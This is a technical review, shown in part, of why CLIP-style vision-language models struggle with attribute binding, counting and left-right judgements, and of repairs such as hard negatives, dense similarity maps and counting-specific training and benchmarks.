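Developers can have a model rewrite the captions instead of paying annotators. Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, did this for DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images. One original caption was just "Western Kingbird". The new one describes a small grey and yellow bird on a brown branch. It adds colours and a position but loses the species name, and models already see too few examples of rare concepts like this.

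Fuller captions can improve results substantially. Ghosh and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 once on original web captions and once on rewritten ones. Its average score for matching images with captions on two similar collections, COCO and Flickr, rose from 12.9% to 32.6% with the rewritten captions. Some of the gain may come from style, because the test captions are full descriptions, much closer to the rewritten captions than to web text. The scores also do not measure counting or spatial judgement separately.

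Machine-written text can also get these details wrong. GPT-4 wrote much of the training text for LLaVA-1.5, and 12.4% of that text contains a number from two to ten. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 6.0% states a correct, visible count. They also found descriptions that put an object on the left when it was on the right.

Even accurate captions may not be enough to teach CLIP models to tell left from right. *Discarded or Unreachable* (2026) reports on 24 CLIP models trained from scratch with different shares of captions that stated a true spatial relation. Accuracy at telling left from right stayed at 50%, the rate expected from guessing, even when every caption stated a true relation.

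## What the training objective and the single image vector fail to keep

Accurate captions alone did not teach CLIP models to tell left from right, and the contrastive loss may help explain why. To pick "a dog left of a sofa" out of a batch, a model usually only has to recognise a dog and a sofa. Suppose the caption scores 0.30 with its image, while the other 32,767 captions in the batch describe unrelated things and score 0.10. At CLIP's scale of 100, the loss for choosing among the captions is

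$$-\log\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+32{,}767\,e^{10}}=\log\left(1+32{,}767\,e^{-20}\right)\approx 0.00007$$

The loss is already near 0, its minimum, so learning the meaning of "left" would barely lower it. If the batch also included the mirrored caption "a sofa left of a dog", and that caption also scored 0.30, the loss would rise to log 2, or about 0.69, roughly ten thousand times its previous value. The model could then lower the loss only by distinguishing the two captions.

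Mirrored captions rarely appear in the same batch, though. If one image in 10,000 had its mirrored caption in the batch, learning the difference would lower the average loss by only about 0.00007. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves a similar result for binding, which means matching each attribute to the right object. In a simplified loss with one wrong caption per image, ignoring binding raises the loss by at most log 2 times the share of wrong captions that use the same words as the right one, plus a term that is tiny if unrelated captions are easy to reject. Even a model that got every binding backwards would have only a slightly higher loss.

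Real batches also contain wrong captions that are closer to the right one than those in the example. A caption about another dog on another sofa that scored 0.28 would raise the loss to 0.13. CLIP is therefore trained to tell similar pictures apart, but mostly by differences other than position, because few web captions mention positions. The result is often called bag-of-words behaviour, because the model treats a caption as an unordered collection of words. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that this behaviour persists in larger CLIP and SigLIP models.

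### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a wrong caption or image that closely resembles the right one. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) used hard negative captions to build ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a test with more than 50,000 cases. In the relation test, a model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The attribute test swaps descriptions, pairing "the crouched cat and the open door" with a caption about an open cat and a crouched door. Random guessing would score 50% on either test. OpenAI's CLIP scored 62% on attributes, 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs.

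Yuksekgonul and colleagues then asked why standard tests had not exposed this weakness. They took two datasets used to test how well models match images with captions, and shuffled the words in every caption. In another version, they cut each image into nine pieces and rearranged them. Most models did only slightly worse. CLIP is pretrained on the same kind of matching task, so they argued that a model can do well at it while ignoring order.

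Their remedy was to put hard negatives into the batches. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO's captioned photographs, adding similar images to each batch and a shuffled version of every caption. The resulting model is called NegCLIP. For image i, the loss for choosing among the captions becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}+\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot \tilde y_j}}$$

where ỹⱼ is the vector of the shuffled version of caption j. This brings the rare case with a loss of 0.69 into every batch. Other methods, including SVLC and DAC, keep CLIP's loss and add a separate term for the hard negatives, according to *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025).

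NegCLIP does much better than the original CLIP on ARO. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, report that it scored 81% on relations, compared with 63% for CLIP. It picked the correct COCO caption over four scrambled versions 86% of the time, compared with 48% for CLIP.

These gains overstate the improvement, because the wrong captions are often implausible (grass eating horses) or ungrammatical (scrambled sentences), so a model can reject them without using the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models with no access to the image beat leading vision-language models on the existing benchmarks of this type. It introduced a new benchmark, with fluent and plausible wrong captions written by a language model, and concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated the benefit of such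 repairs. Some of the gain is real, since NegCLIP scores 75% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions and the original CLIP scores 62%.

### Crops, resolution and crowded pictures

The image encoder may also lose information that would help lower the training loss. OpenAI pretrained CLIP on a random square crop of each image but left the caption unchanged. A square crop of a photograph in the common 3:2 format leaves out at least a third of it, so the crop of a picture captioned "three dogs" may show only two. An object on the left of the photograph can also end up in the middle of the crop, although its position relative to other objects stays the same. Cropping could therefore weaken the link between images and words for number or absolute position. This is conjecture, and testing it would require training the same model with and without cropping.

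*Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (2023) took ten random crops of the same image, each at least 90% of the original width, and found that a trained CLIP model's answer could change from one crop to another.

Low resolution is a more obvious problem for small objects. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels square to 224 reduces an object 250 pixels wide to 14 pixels, the width of a single patch in ViT-L/14. *DetailCLIP* (2022) found that CLIP's ability to match images with text declined steadily as the objects in the images became smaller.

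Recent encoders still miss small details in high-resolution images. *Clipstral* (2026) tested several of them with captions that differ in one such detail. Every model scored within ten percentage points of the 36.0% expected from guessing, although people can make out the details. The researchers' own model reached 67.5% when given a crop around the detail. Its scores on ordinary image search hardly change between 224 and 1,036 pixels, so the usual tests do not reveal the problem. Some of the other models could not process the long captions in full, which may also have lowered their scores.

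More pixels help, but they don't fully solve the problem. *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) found that a fine-tuned CLIP got better at naming regions of an image as the input grew from 224 to 512 pixels. *PCLM* (2026) locates small objects with an unmodified CLIP by magnifying nine parts of a 224-pixel image and encoding each separately. On COCO, its average precision was 4.1 points higher than when CLIP processed the whole of the same image enlarged to 448 pixels. Neither version had more detail to work with, so the advantage came from encoding the parts separately or from CLIP performing poorly at an unfamiliar input size. The advantage shrank to 0.9 points when the whole-image version received the original photograph at 640 pixels.

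A single vector may also keep less information about each object when a picture is crowded. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes to read the colours of a given shape from CLIP's pooled vector. Accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects in the scene to around 60% with many. But the task also became harder, because a crowded scene could contain several cubes, for example, and the probe had to get all their colours right. Attributing the decline to pooling would require running the same test on the patch features.

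Self-attention might make exact counts especially hard to keep. Its weights add up to 1, so it takes a weighted average of vectors, and the average of six identical vectors is the same as the average of three. The model may still be able to count, because background patches and position vectors can carry information about the number.

The text encoder compresses its input in a similar way. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compared the vector at a caption's end marker with a bag-of-words baseline. For single sentences, CLIP's vector kept 98% of the baseline's signal about colour but only 52% about spatial relations. Widening the text encoder from 512 to 768 dimensions did not help.

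### The argument that an ideal CLIP cannot exist

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no amount of training could solve these problems. They ask whether any arrangement of unit vectors, however obtained, could meet four conditions:

- **Content:** an image scores higher with the names of the objects in it than with the names of absent ones. Images of the same object are also closer to each other than to images of something else.
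- **Attributes:** an image of a red car and a black ball gets a different vector from one of a black car and a red ball.
- **Layout:** images of the same objects get different vectors if the objects are in different places, and images that share a position or relation are closer than images that do not.
- **Negation:** an image of a dog scores lower with "not a dog" than with other captions.

The proof starts from the content condition. Let u₁ to u_M be the vectors of images that show one object each. The vector v of an image with objects 1 and 2 should be close to u₁ and u₂ and far from the rest. Kang and colleagues turn this into a maximisation over unit vectors:

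$$v=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\,v\cdot\Big(u_1+u_2-\sum_{j=3}^{M}u_j\Big)=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\,v\cdot\Big(2u_1+2u_2-\sum_{j=1}^{M}u_j\Big)$$

They take the last sum to be about zero, which leaves

$$v=\frac{u_1+u_2}{\|u_1+u_2\|}$$

This is their superposition lemma: the vector for two objects is the sum of the vectors for each, scaled to length 1.

They then treat colour as a small addition to an object's vector, so a red car is mostly "car" plus some "red". By the lemma, the vector for a picture of a red car and a black ball is a sum of car, ball, red and black. Swapping the colours gives a sum of the same four terms, so both pictures get the same vector, which violates the attribute condition.

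CLIP shows some signs of superposition. If k objects have unit vectors at right angles to each other, the sum of those vectors, scaled to unit length, has an inner product of 1/√k with each of them, or 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues found that COCO photographs with more objects were less similar to the name of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the similarity was about as low as for images of random noise.

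One of several gaps in the proof is that the lemma assumes v maximises one particular formula. The content condition only requires some scores to be higher than others, and many other vectors meet it. For example, we could tilt the shared vector of the two car-and-ball pictures by 10 degrees for one picture and by 10 degrees the opposite way for the other, at right angles to the captions that name single objects. Each score with those captions would fall by 1.5%, so their order would stay the same, but the inner product of the two pictures would fall from 1 to 0.94. Because CLIP multiplies scores by 100, it would then give the right caption about 400 times the probability of the swapped one, if each full caption has the same vector as its picture.

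The approximation in the lemma is also doubtful. Kang and colleagues justify it by saying that random vectors in many dimensions point in all directions about equally. The average of 500 such vectors is close to zero, but their sum has a length of about 22 (√500), compared with about 2.8 for 2u₁ + 2u₂. The sum is exactly zero if the angles between all the vectors are equal and as wide as possible, an arrangement they use in their proof about negation.

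The layout proof has the same weakness as the lemma. It uses three pictures of the same two objects. The first picture shares a position with the second and a relation with the third, so the part of its vector that represents layout should have a positive inner product with the same part of each of the other two vectors. The researchers again maximise a formula, which makes the layout parts of the second and third vectors exact opposites, so the first cannot be close to both. But the condition itself doesn't require opposites. If the second and third parts pointed 60 degrees to either side of the first, both inner products would be positive.

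The abstract also claims more than the paper proves. It says that no such space can achieve "any two" of the four abilities, but the main text only sets out conflicts between the content condition and each of the others. This does not rule out a space that handles, for example, attributes and layout but not content.

Lo proves that 512 dimensions are enough to arrange the vectors for all scenes of up to 256 objects so that every object present in a scene scores higher than every absent one. In the same arrangement, each image's own caption scores higher than all others, including those with swapped attributes. The proof doesn't cover layout or negation, and it doesn't require images of the same object to be close together. It also doesn't show that training would find such an arrangement.

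### What each encoder knows about binding

Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether CLIP's vectors lose information about which attribute belongs to which object. In one of their datasets, each picture shows two computer-drawn animals in different colours, such as a blue elephant and a red lion. When ViT-L/14 had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But a linear probe on the image vector identified the colour of a given animal 95% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A probe on the text vector reached 100%.

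A high probe score alone does not prove that a vector binds colours to objects. The researchers trained encoders to list the colours in a scene without linking them to shapes. On pictures of simple shapes, probes on these image encoders scored 66%, compared with 96% for CLIP's. CLIP's lead over these encoders is therefore better evidence of binding than its lead over chance.

The task in a second experiment was to tell whether a picture full of green spheres and red cubes also contained one red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors was correct more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture, while zero-shot classification did no better than guessing. For colours, CLIP's problem is largely that zero-shot classification fails to use information that the image vector contains.

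To make the information accessible, Koishigarina and colleagues added a learned matrix A to the similarity score, which became x · Ay. They left both encoders unchanged. Training the matrix with swapped captions raised accuracy on the animal pictures from 50% to 90% or more. The matrix acts on the finished 768-number vectors, so the information is still present after CLIP's final projection.

The same method gives some of the clearest evidence that the content of the batches matters. On the computer-drawn pictures, the matrix learned binding about as well without hard negatives as with them. These scenes use only a few objects and colours, so ordinary batches already contain very similar captions. Captions in COCO vary much more, and a matrix trained on that dataset scored 82% on ARO's relation test with hard negatives but only 59% without them.

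The repair has clear limits:

- The matrix does not generalise to new pairs. In a test where some pairs, such as brown cubes, never appeared in training, accuracy on those pairs was 1.3%.
- It makes ordinary classification worse. ImageNet accuracy fell from 56% to 46% after training on COCO.
- Learning about attributes does not help with position. The score on What's Up, a set of photographs with four captions each that differ in a spatial relation, stayed at 31%, where guessing gets 25%. When the researchers trained the matrix on half of those photographs, it reached 54% on the other half.

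Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, offer an explanation for the failure on new pairs. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of its objects' vectors, much as the superposition lemma says. But the vector for "red cube" is not just "red" plus "cube", so swapping two objects' colours changes the scene's vector. CLIP seems to learn these combinations case by case. When they trained small networks to predict CLIP's image vectors for new combinations, the predictions identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. The image and text encoders may therefore represent an unfamiliar combination differently.

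Uselis and colleagues also trained small pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects. With enough variety in the training data, these models matched new combinations almost perfectly, even though each encoder still produced a single vector for comparison. In the largest test, with 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects used in training grew from 30% to 40%. This contradicts the claim that a single vector cannot represent both content and binding, although the scenes were far simpler than photographs.

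### Comparing every word with every patch

Kang and colleagues instead conclude from their theorem that any repair must do more than compare one image vector with one text vector. Their dense cosine similarity map contains the similarity between each word or word fragment in the caption and each image patch. For ViT-B/16, the map has 30 rows for the text and 197 columns, one for each of the 196 patches and one for the class token. A small network with two convolutional layers turns the map into a single score, while CLIP's weights stay frozen.

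The order of the columns preserves the position of each patch, and the order of the rows preserves the word order. Words such as "left of" have no visible counterpart, so their similarities to the patches are mostly noise. The researchers replace those rows with fixed random patterns, one for each relation, which the network learns to recognise. They trained it on about 20,000 examples with hard negatives. These are its scores in per cent:

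| Test | Guessing | CLIP ViT-B/16 | NegCLIP | Dense map, trained on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What's Up, spatial relations | 25.0 | 30.5 | 33.2 | 63.7 |
| COCO, positions and relations | 50.0 | 48.9 | 46.1 | 72.4 |
| Visual Genome, positions and relations | 50.0 | 51.5 | 47.2 | 67.0 |
| CLEVR, colours and shapes | 25.0 | 20.2 | 21.8 | 39.9 |
| ARO, attributes | 50.0 | 61.8 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
| COCO, negation | 25.0 | 41.5 | 31.4 | 48.6 |

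The improvement on spatial relations is large, and it comes from features that CLIP already computes. NegCLIP is hardly better than CLIP on these tests, so hard negatives made from shuffled COCO captions did little to improve judgements of position. Without the random patterns, the dense map's score on What's Up fell from 62.6% to 48.6% in a version trained on computer-generated pictures.

Kang and colleagues also trained a network to score captions from the two pooled vectors alone. It got 25.4% on What's Up, no better than guessing, which they see as support for their theorem. However, a small transformer given the whole map scored only 29.4%, so a low score can also mean that a network failed to learn the task. Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix scored 54%, so the pooled vectors do contain some usable information about position, although the matrix had the advantage of training on photographs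 from the same collection.

The dense map loses much of what makes CLIP practical. A search engine would have to store 197 vectors per image instead of one, and run the scoring network on every image-caption pair. Accuracy at naming flower species also fell, from 67.7% to 43.7%. Natural sentences are difficult too, because the words that express relations have to be identified for the network. Kang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to find these words and simplify long captions. With this help, accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped-object captions rose only from 60.2% to 63.8%.

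## Counting objects

CLIP's main weakness in counting is with exact numbers above about three. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023) used the original CLIP to search web images for phrases such as "a photo of six dogs". For more than three objects, it often returned pictures with the wrong number, and often the same pictures for several different numbers. For "nine hearts", it returned a picture that contained 11 hearts and the digit 9. Ordinary captions do little to correct such mistakes because, the researchers found, they typically describe more than six objects as "many" or "a group of".

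CLIP counts somewhat better on web images than on computer-drawn ones. On CountBench, which Paiss and colleagues built from captioned web images, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 picks the right number between two and ten 31.7% of the time. That is 23% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, compared with 15% on CLEVR's drawn scenes. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on drawings of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures on a white background. The model picked the right number from 12 options 20.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing, and its wrong answers were off by 24 on average. These comparisons are loose because the tests use different numbers of objects and different captions.

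Object size also matters. In Fu and colleagues' standard pictures, which are 1,024 pixels wide, each object is about 50 pixels wide. CLIP shrinks the objects to about 11 pixels, a third of the width of a ViT-B/32 patch. In another set, the total area of the objects stays constant, so pictures with fewer objects have larger ones. The average accuracy of CLIP and two weak generative models was 32% on this set, up from 20% on the standard one. Larger objects may be easier to see, but in this set their size also indicates how many there are.

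### Number in CLIP's vectors

In *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of CLIP's poor counting by comparing the vectors that nine of OpenAI's CLIP models produce for words and pictures. They did not use a classification task.

A test of the text encoder measured how similar 25 number words from 0 to 100 were to "fewer" and to "more". The scores rose and fell irregularly as the numbers increased, with similar peaks and troughs across the models, and "zero" was the closest word to both. If the vectors reflected size, small numbers should be closer to "fewer" and large ones to "more". Words for neighbouring numbers did have similar vectors, so the text encoder captures some numerical order.

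The researchers drew images with different numbers of circles in random positions. The vectors of these images were all close together. When the researchers compared the images with the words "fewer" and "more", most models' scores hardly changed with the number of circles. The scores of the two ViT-L models did change, but in the same way for both words.

Zhang and colleagues' tests support a weaker claim than their conclusion that CLIP does not understand quantity in text, in images or across the two. "Fewer" and "more" only make sense relative to another number, so even a person could not say which of them describes a picture of 12 circles. Small distances between the pictures are also expected because the pictures differ only in their circles, and a linear classifier can use a small difference if it is consistent.

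Linear probes find information about number in image features. OpenAI's probe on CLEVR scored more than twice as high as zero-shot classification, so part of the counting problem is that zero-shot classification fails to use this information. Fu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features from each layer of several encoders, using pictures of coloured dots. They could read the number from the average of the patch features in early layers, but from the class token only in later ones. However, all the dots were the same size, so more dots meant more coloured area, and the probes may have measured area instead of number. The probes also had to distinguish only 12 numbers, and the larger ones were far apart (46, 74 and 100, for example).

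Evidence from more realistic scenes is similar but less clear. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found that the image encoders of small generative models represent small numbers of pedestrians or traffic barrels well, though not perfectly, at short distances and less well at longer ones. Better features may also help. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained CLIP's image encoder to agree with DINOv2, a network that learns from images alone. This training improved the encoder's results on a group of tests that includes counting and spatial relations, particularly with linear probes.

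The text encoder represents numbers only roughly. Fu and colleagues gave it sentences of the form "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 100 and found the direction in which the resulting vectors varied most. The rank correlation between position along that direction and n was 0.61, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for the language models inside the four models that counted best in their study.

### Training with swapped numbers

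Paiss and colleagues suspected two causes: captions seldom state a correct count, and the contrastive loss barely rewards a model for learning one. To address the first, they built a training set from web images:

1. They kept only captions containing a number from "two" to "ten" written as a word. Digits and larger numbers mostly referred to things like dates, times and addresses.
2. They ran an object detector on each image and assumed that the caption's number referred to the most common object. They kept the pair only if the detector found exactly that many.
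3. They partly evened out the numbers, because "two" was about 1,000 times as common as "ten". The final set has about 37,000 pairs for each number from two to six, falling to about 7,000 for seven and 1,500 for ten.

To address the second cause, they gave every pair in this set a false caption by swapping the number, so that "five dogs" might become "eight dogs". For N such pairs with image vectors xₖ, true captions yₖ and false captions ỹₖ, they added this loss:

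$$L_{count}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{x_k\cdot y_k}}{e^{x_k\cdot y_k}+e^{x_k\cdot\tilde y_k}}$$

The two captions differ only in the number word, so the model can lower the counting loss only by using the number. The total loss is CLIP's usual loss plus λ times the counting loss, and λ = 1 worked best. Each batch of 32,768 pairs contained 1,024 from the counting set. The rest were ordinary web pairs, included to preserve the model's existing abilities. A larger share of counting pairs lowered the score on CountBench, which the researchers attributed to overfitting.

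They built CountBench by running the same filter on LAION-400M, another open web collection. The filter found more than 158,000 images for "two" but only about 100 for "ten". After checking the images by hand, the team kept 60 for each number, or 540 in total, none of them from the training set. The model has to choose among nine versions of the original caption that differ only in the number, so guessing gets 11.1%. These are the results for ViT-B/32:

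| Version | Accuracy | Average distance from the true number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 31.7% | 1.53 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary web pairs | 32.9% | 1.44 |
| With the counting set, without the added loss | 44.3% | 0.97 |
| With the added loss, on captions not checked by the detector | 49.8% | 1.28 |
| With the counting set and the added loss | 75.9% | 0.49 |

With 540 images, the 95% margins of error are about 4 points, so the main differences are reliable. Compared with fine-tuning on ordinary image-caption pairs, using checked captions alone adds 11 points, using the added loss with unchecked captions adds 17, and using the added loss with checked captions adds 43. This is good experimental evidence that both the captions and the objective limit how well CLIP counts. The finished model still compares one image vector with one text vector, so a pooled vector can contain enough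 information to distinguish most counts up to ten.

Average zero-shot accuracy across the 11 datasets that Paiss and colleagues tested barely changed, going from 61.3% for the original model to 60.9%, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 62.9% to 64.1%. EuroSAT accuracy fell from 45.2% to 37.7%, but fine-tuning on ordinary web pairs also produced a drop about half as large. The same method raised the EuroSAT score of BASIC-S, another CLIP-style model, from 28.4% to 46.0%, so training a model to count does not consistently harm its classification of satellite images.

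The text encoder improved as well. On prompts asking for two to ten objects, the text-to-image generator Imagen produced the right number in 20% of pictures when trained with the original CLIP ViT-L/14 text encoder, and in 50% when trained with the counting version.

CountBench probably makes the model look better at counting than it is. The same filter selected the training and test images, so both contain only objects that a detector can count. Many of the images with more objects show simple arrangements on a flat background, and those with nine objects are often grids. A model could learn to associate a grid with "nine" without counting. The researchers report errors on images whose grid layout is typical of another number. They did not test numbers above ten.

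### Adding up the patches

A different approach is to estimate how many objects lie in each part of the image and add up the results. *CLIP-Count* (Jiang, Liu and Chen, 2023) does this with the patch features that CLIP normally discards. The user types the name of an object, such as "apple", and the program estimates how many the picture contains.

CLIP-Count starts from the patch features of OpenAI's ViT-B/16. A learned matrix converts each one into a vector pᵢ of the same length as the text vector y. The first stage of training teaches the model to match patches with the object's name. If P is the set of patches that contain the object and Q is the set of all other patches, the loss is

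$$L=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{s(p_i,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{i\in P}e^{s(p_i,y)/\tau}+\sum_{k\in Q}e^{s(p_k,y)/\tau}}$$

where s is the cosine similarity and τ is 0.07. The loss raises the similarity between "apple" and the patches with apples, and lowers it for the others. CLIP's original weights stay frozen, but the model learns 20 extra vectors for each layer of the image encoder.

In the second stage, an attention module combines the text with the patches, and a small convolutional network turns the result into a density map D. The training target for this map replaces each object with a small blob whose values add up to 1. The estimated count is therefore the sum over the whole map:

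$$\hat N=\sum_{u,v}D(u,v)$$

Addition preserves information that averaging can lose, because six apples contribute twice as much to the sum as three. The text only has to name the object, which CLIP handles well, so it does not matter that web captions leave out numbers. The network also solves the same local problem across the image, so pictures with a few apples help it learn to count many.

This approach requires more detailed labels. Jiang and colleagues trained on FSC-147, a collection of 6,135 images in which annotators marked every object of one type with a dot. According to *The MixCount Dataset* (2026), each image contains between 7 and 3,731 marked objects. None of the 147 object types appears in both the training and test images, so the model has to count types it was never trained on. *ProgRoCC* (2025) trains a crowd counter on rough counts instead of dots, so annotators don't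 have to mark every person.

On the FSC-147 test images, CLIP-Count's estimates are off by about 18 objects on average (a mean absolute error of 17.78). By comparison, the counter in *Click and Count* (2026) has a mean absolute error of 12.31 when the user clicks on one example object, and is off by 26% of the true number on average. CLIP-Count therefore gives a rough estimate, and its result is little evidence of whether it could tell six objects from seven.

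CLIP's patch features need adapting before they work well for counting. Without extra vectors in the encoder, CLIP-Count's error was between 28.8 and 33.8, depending on how the program combined text and patches. Adding the vectors lowered the error to 18.8, and adding the patch-matching loss lowered it further to 17.8. *VLCounter* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result. Its baseline computes the similarity between the object's name and each patch, then passes this similarity map and the patch features to a decoder. The baseline's error was 32.20. The full VLCounter system adds the text vector to the extra vectors in every layer, so the encoder can emphasise the named object, and rescales the similarity map before decoding. Its error is 17.05. Both systems change the patch features before counting, so their success does not prove that the original features contained accurate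 counts.

CLIP-Count and VLCounter also work on a new type of picture, overhead views of car parks. On the CARPK dataset, which averages 62 cars per image, CLIP-Count's error was 11.96 and VLCounter's was 6.46, without any training on that dataset. Some of CLIP-Count's remaining errors come from ambiguous names. For example, given "sunglasses", it may count each lens separately.

### Numbers beyond the training range

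A model that adds up local evidence can, in principle, count beyond the numbers it saw in training, but the model tested in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did not. It was a small generative model, trained from scratch to count black stones in pictures of Go boards up to 49 and characters in text up to 99. It named the number of stones perfectly up to 49 and was wrong every time after that, although it had learned the higher numbers from text. Its wrong answers clustered on a few numbers, including 49, 5 and 6.

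The researchers then trained a linear probe to detect whether an individual patch contained a black stone, again using boards with at most 49. Adding up the probe's answers gave the right total up to 120. The researchers did this addition outside the model, so the result shows that the patch features remained reliable on fuller boards, not that the model had calculated the total. There is some evidence that the model had usable information about quantity, since it could judge whether a board and a string of text had equal numbers with more than 70% accuracy between 50 and 99, where guessing gets 50%.

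Pang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is connecting a visual quantity with a number word. They did not test CLIP, but the version of CLIP trained to count may have the same difficulty, because its extra training only covers number words up to "ten". Using a density map avoids the problem because the count is calculated as a sum, with no need to choose a word. However, each stone in the experiment fitted exactly into one patch, so photographs with overlapping objects would be a harder test.

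### The best text-guided counters

Errors on FSC-147 have fallen by about half since CLIP-Count. *Expanding Zero-Shot Object Counting with Rich Prompts* (2025) lowered the error to 15.78 with more detailed text. The best text-only result in a survey by Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026), *Object Counting Across Modalities*, is 12.41, for a system called QICA. The survey's list leaves out GroundingREC, which builds on a detector that locates objects named in text, and *CountEx* (2026), which reports the lowest text-only error of the systems in this table:

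| Counter | What the user provides | Mean absolute error on FSC-147 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Count (2023) | Object name | 17.78 |
| VLCounter (2024) | Object name | 17.05 |
| QICA (2026) | Text | 12.41 |
| GroundingREC (2024) | Text | 10.12 |
| CountEx (2026) | Caption | 8.63 |
| Click and Count (2026) | Text and one click on an example | 9.77 |
| CountGD++ (2025) | Three marked examples | 6.43 |

Several counting systems no longer rely on CLIP. *CountGD++* (Amini-Naieni and Zisserman, 2025) uses encoders pretrained to detect objects and match them with phrases. It draws a box around each object and counts the boxes. The user can also specify what not to count, such as blueberries among strawberries. If the user provides only text, the system can run a second time using its most confident detections as examples.

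Training on labelled counts still helps. *OCCAM* (2026) lists errors of 23.59 and 24.79 for two text-guided counters that need no such training. Detectors also have limits in crowded pictures. *RT-Counter* (2026) notes that GroundingREC requires heavy computation and has to crop some images because its detector can find at most 900 objects at once.

CountEx, the newer system, still makes some very large errors. Its mean absolute error is half that of CLIP-Count, but its root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, is only about a fifth lower (84.55, compared with 106.62).

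A counter can achieve a low error on FSC-147 without using the text, because annotators labelled only one type of object per image and a program can do well by counting whatever appears most often. CounTR, a counter from 2022, had an error of 14.71 with no input specifying what to count. This was lower than the errors of CLIP-Count and VLCounter, although CounTR used larger images. *Does it Really Count?* (2026) therefore proposes tests of whether text-guided counters respond to the object named. *The MixCount Dataset* provides computer-generated scenes with several types of object, and training on them improved existing counters on real images.

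CountBench covers two to ten objects, while every FSC-147 image has at least seven, so success on one test is weak evidence of success on the other. Owusu and Sheshappanavar found no method that performs competitively across the range from fewer than five objects to more than a thousand. In sparse scenes, density-based counters designed for crowds tend to count objects that are not there. Counters that match objects to examples miss many of them when the objects overlap heavily.

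## Left and right, above and below

Extra training more than doubled CLIP's accuracy at counting up to ten. Telling left from right has proved harder to teach, and ordinary photographs make spatial judgements hard to test. Mugs are usually on tables and rarely under them, so a model can score "a mug on a table" higher than "a mug under a table" without using the image.

### Matched photographs

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) removed this shortcut in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* by photographing household objects they had arranged themselves. Their test, What's Up, has 205 sets of four photographs, taken with a tripod. In 103 of the sets, a small object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. In the others, one object is in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of another on a black tabletop. Little else changes within a set, and all the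 relations are equally common, so it doesn't help to know where mugs usually are. The model chooses among four captions that differ only in the relation. People got every item right in a sample of 100.

Matched photographs also allow a stricter score, which counts how often a model is right about both photographs in an opposite pair, such as "on" and "under". OpenAI's ViT-B/32 picked the right caption for 30.3% of the photographs with tables and chairs, where guessing gets 25%, but it was right about both photographs in only 0.5% of pairs. Guessing independently for each photograph would get both right 6.3% of the time, so the model must often choose the same caption for both.

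Kamath and colleagues also tested whether CLIP represents a relation the same way for different objects. They took the image vector for a mug on a table, subtracted the one for a mug under a table and added the one for a bowl under a table. If "on" and "under" differed by a fixed direction, the result would be closest to a bowl on a table. The result was closest to the expected image in 9% of cases, compared with 61% when the objects differed in colour instead of position.

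Tests without matched photographs can inflate a model's score, as ARO's implausible wrong captions did. Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023), in *What's left can't be right*, point out that left and right avoid this problem, since either object is equally likely to be on the left. On ARO's 15,482 items with these two relations, CLIP and five related models scored between 49% and 52%, where guessing gets 50%. Larger models did no better. Across four OpenCLIP models, ImageNet accuracy rose from 62.9% to 78.0%, while left/right accuracy went from 50.5% to 50.0%.

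*Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) introduced VSR, a set of 10,972 true or false statements about COCO photographs. Annotators saw two photographs of the same two kinds of object and chose a relation that held in only one of them. The statements cover 66 relations, and the scenes are much messier than those in What's Up. People judged 95.4% of a sample correctly. A large open version of CLIP got 56.0% by comparing each statement with its negation or opposite.

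VSR also shows how ambiguous "left" can be. If a bench faces the camera, a plant to its left in the photograph is on the bench's own right. VSR counts a statement as true if it holds from either the viewer's or the object's point of view. Of its 616 true statements about left and right, 84% hold only from the viewer's point of view, 11% only from the object's and 5% from both. A model that judged perfectly by position in the picture would therefore get about one in nine of these statements wrong.

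### Splitting a vector with a mirror

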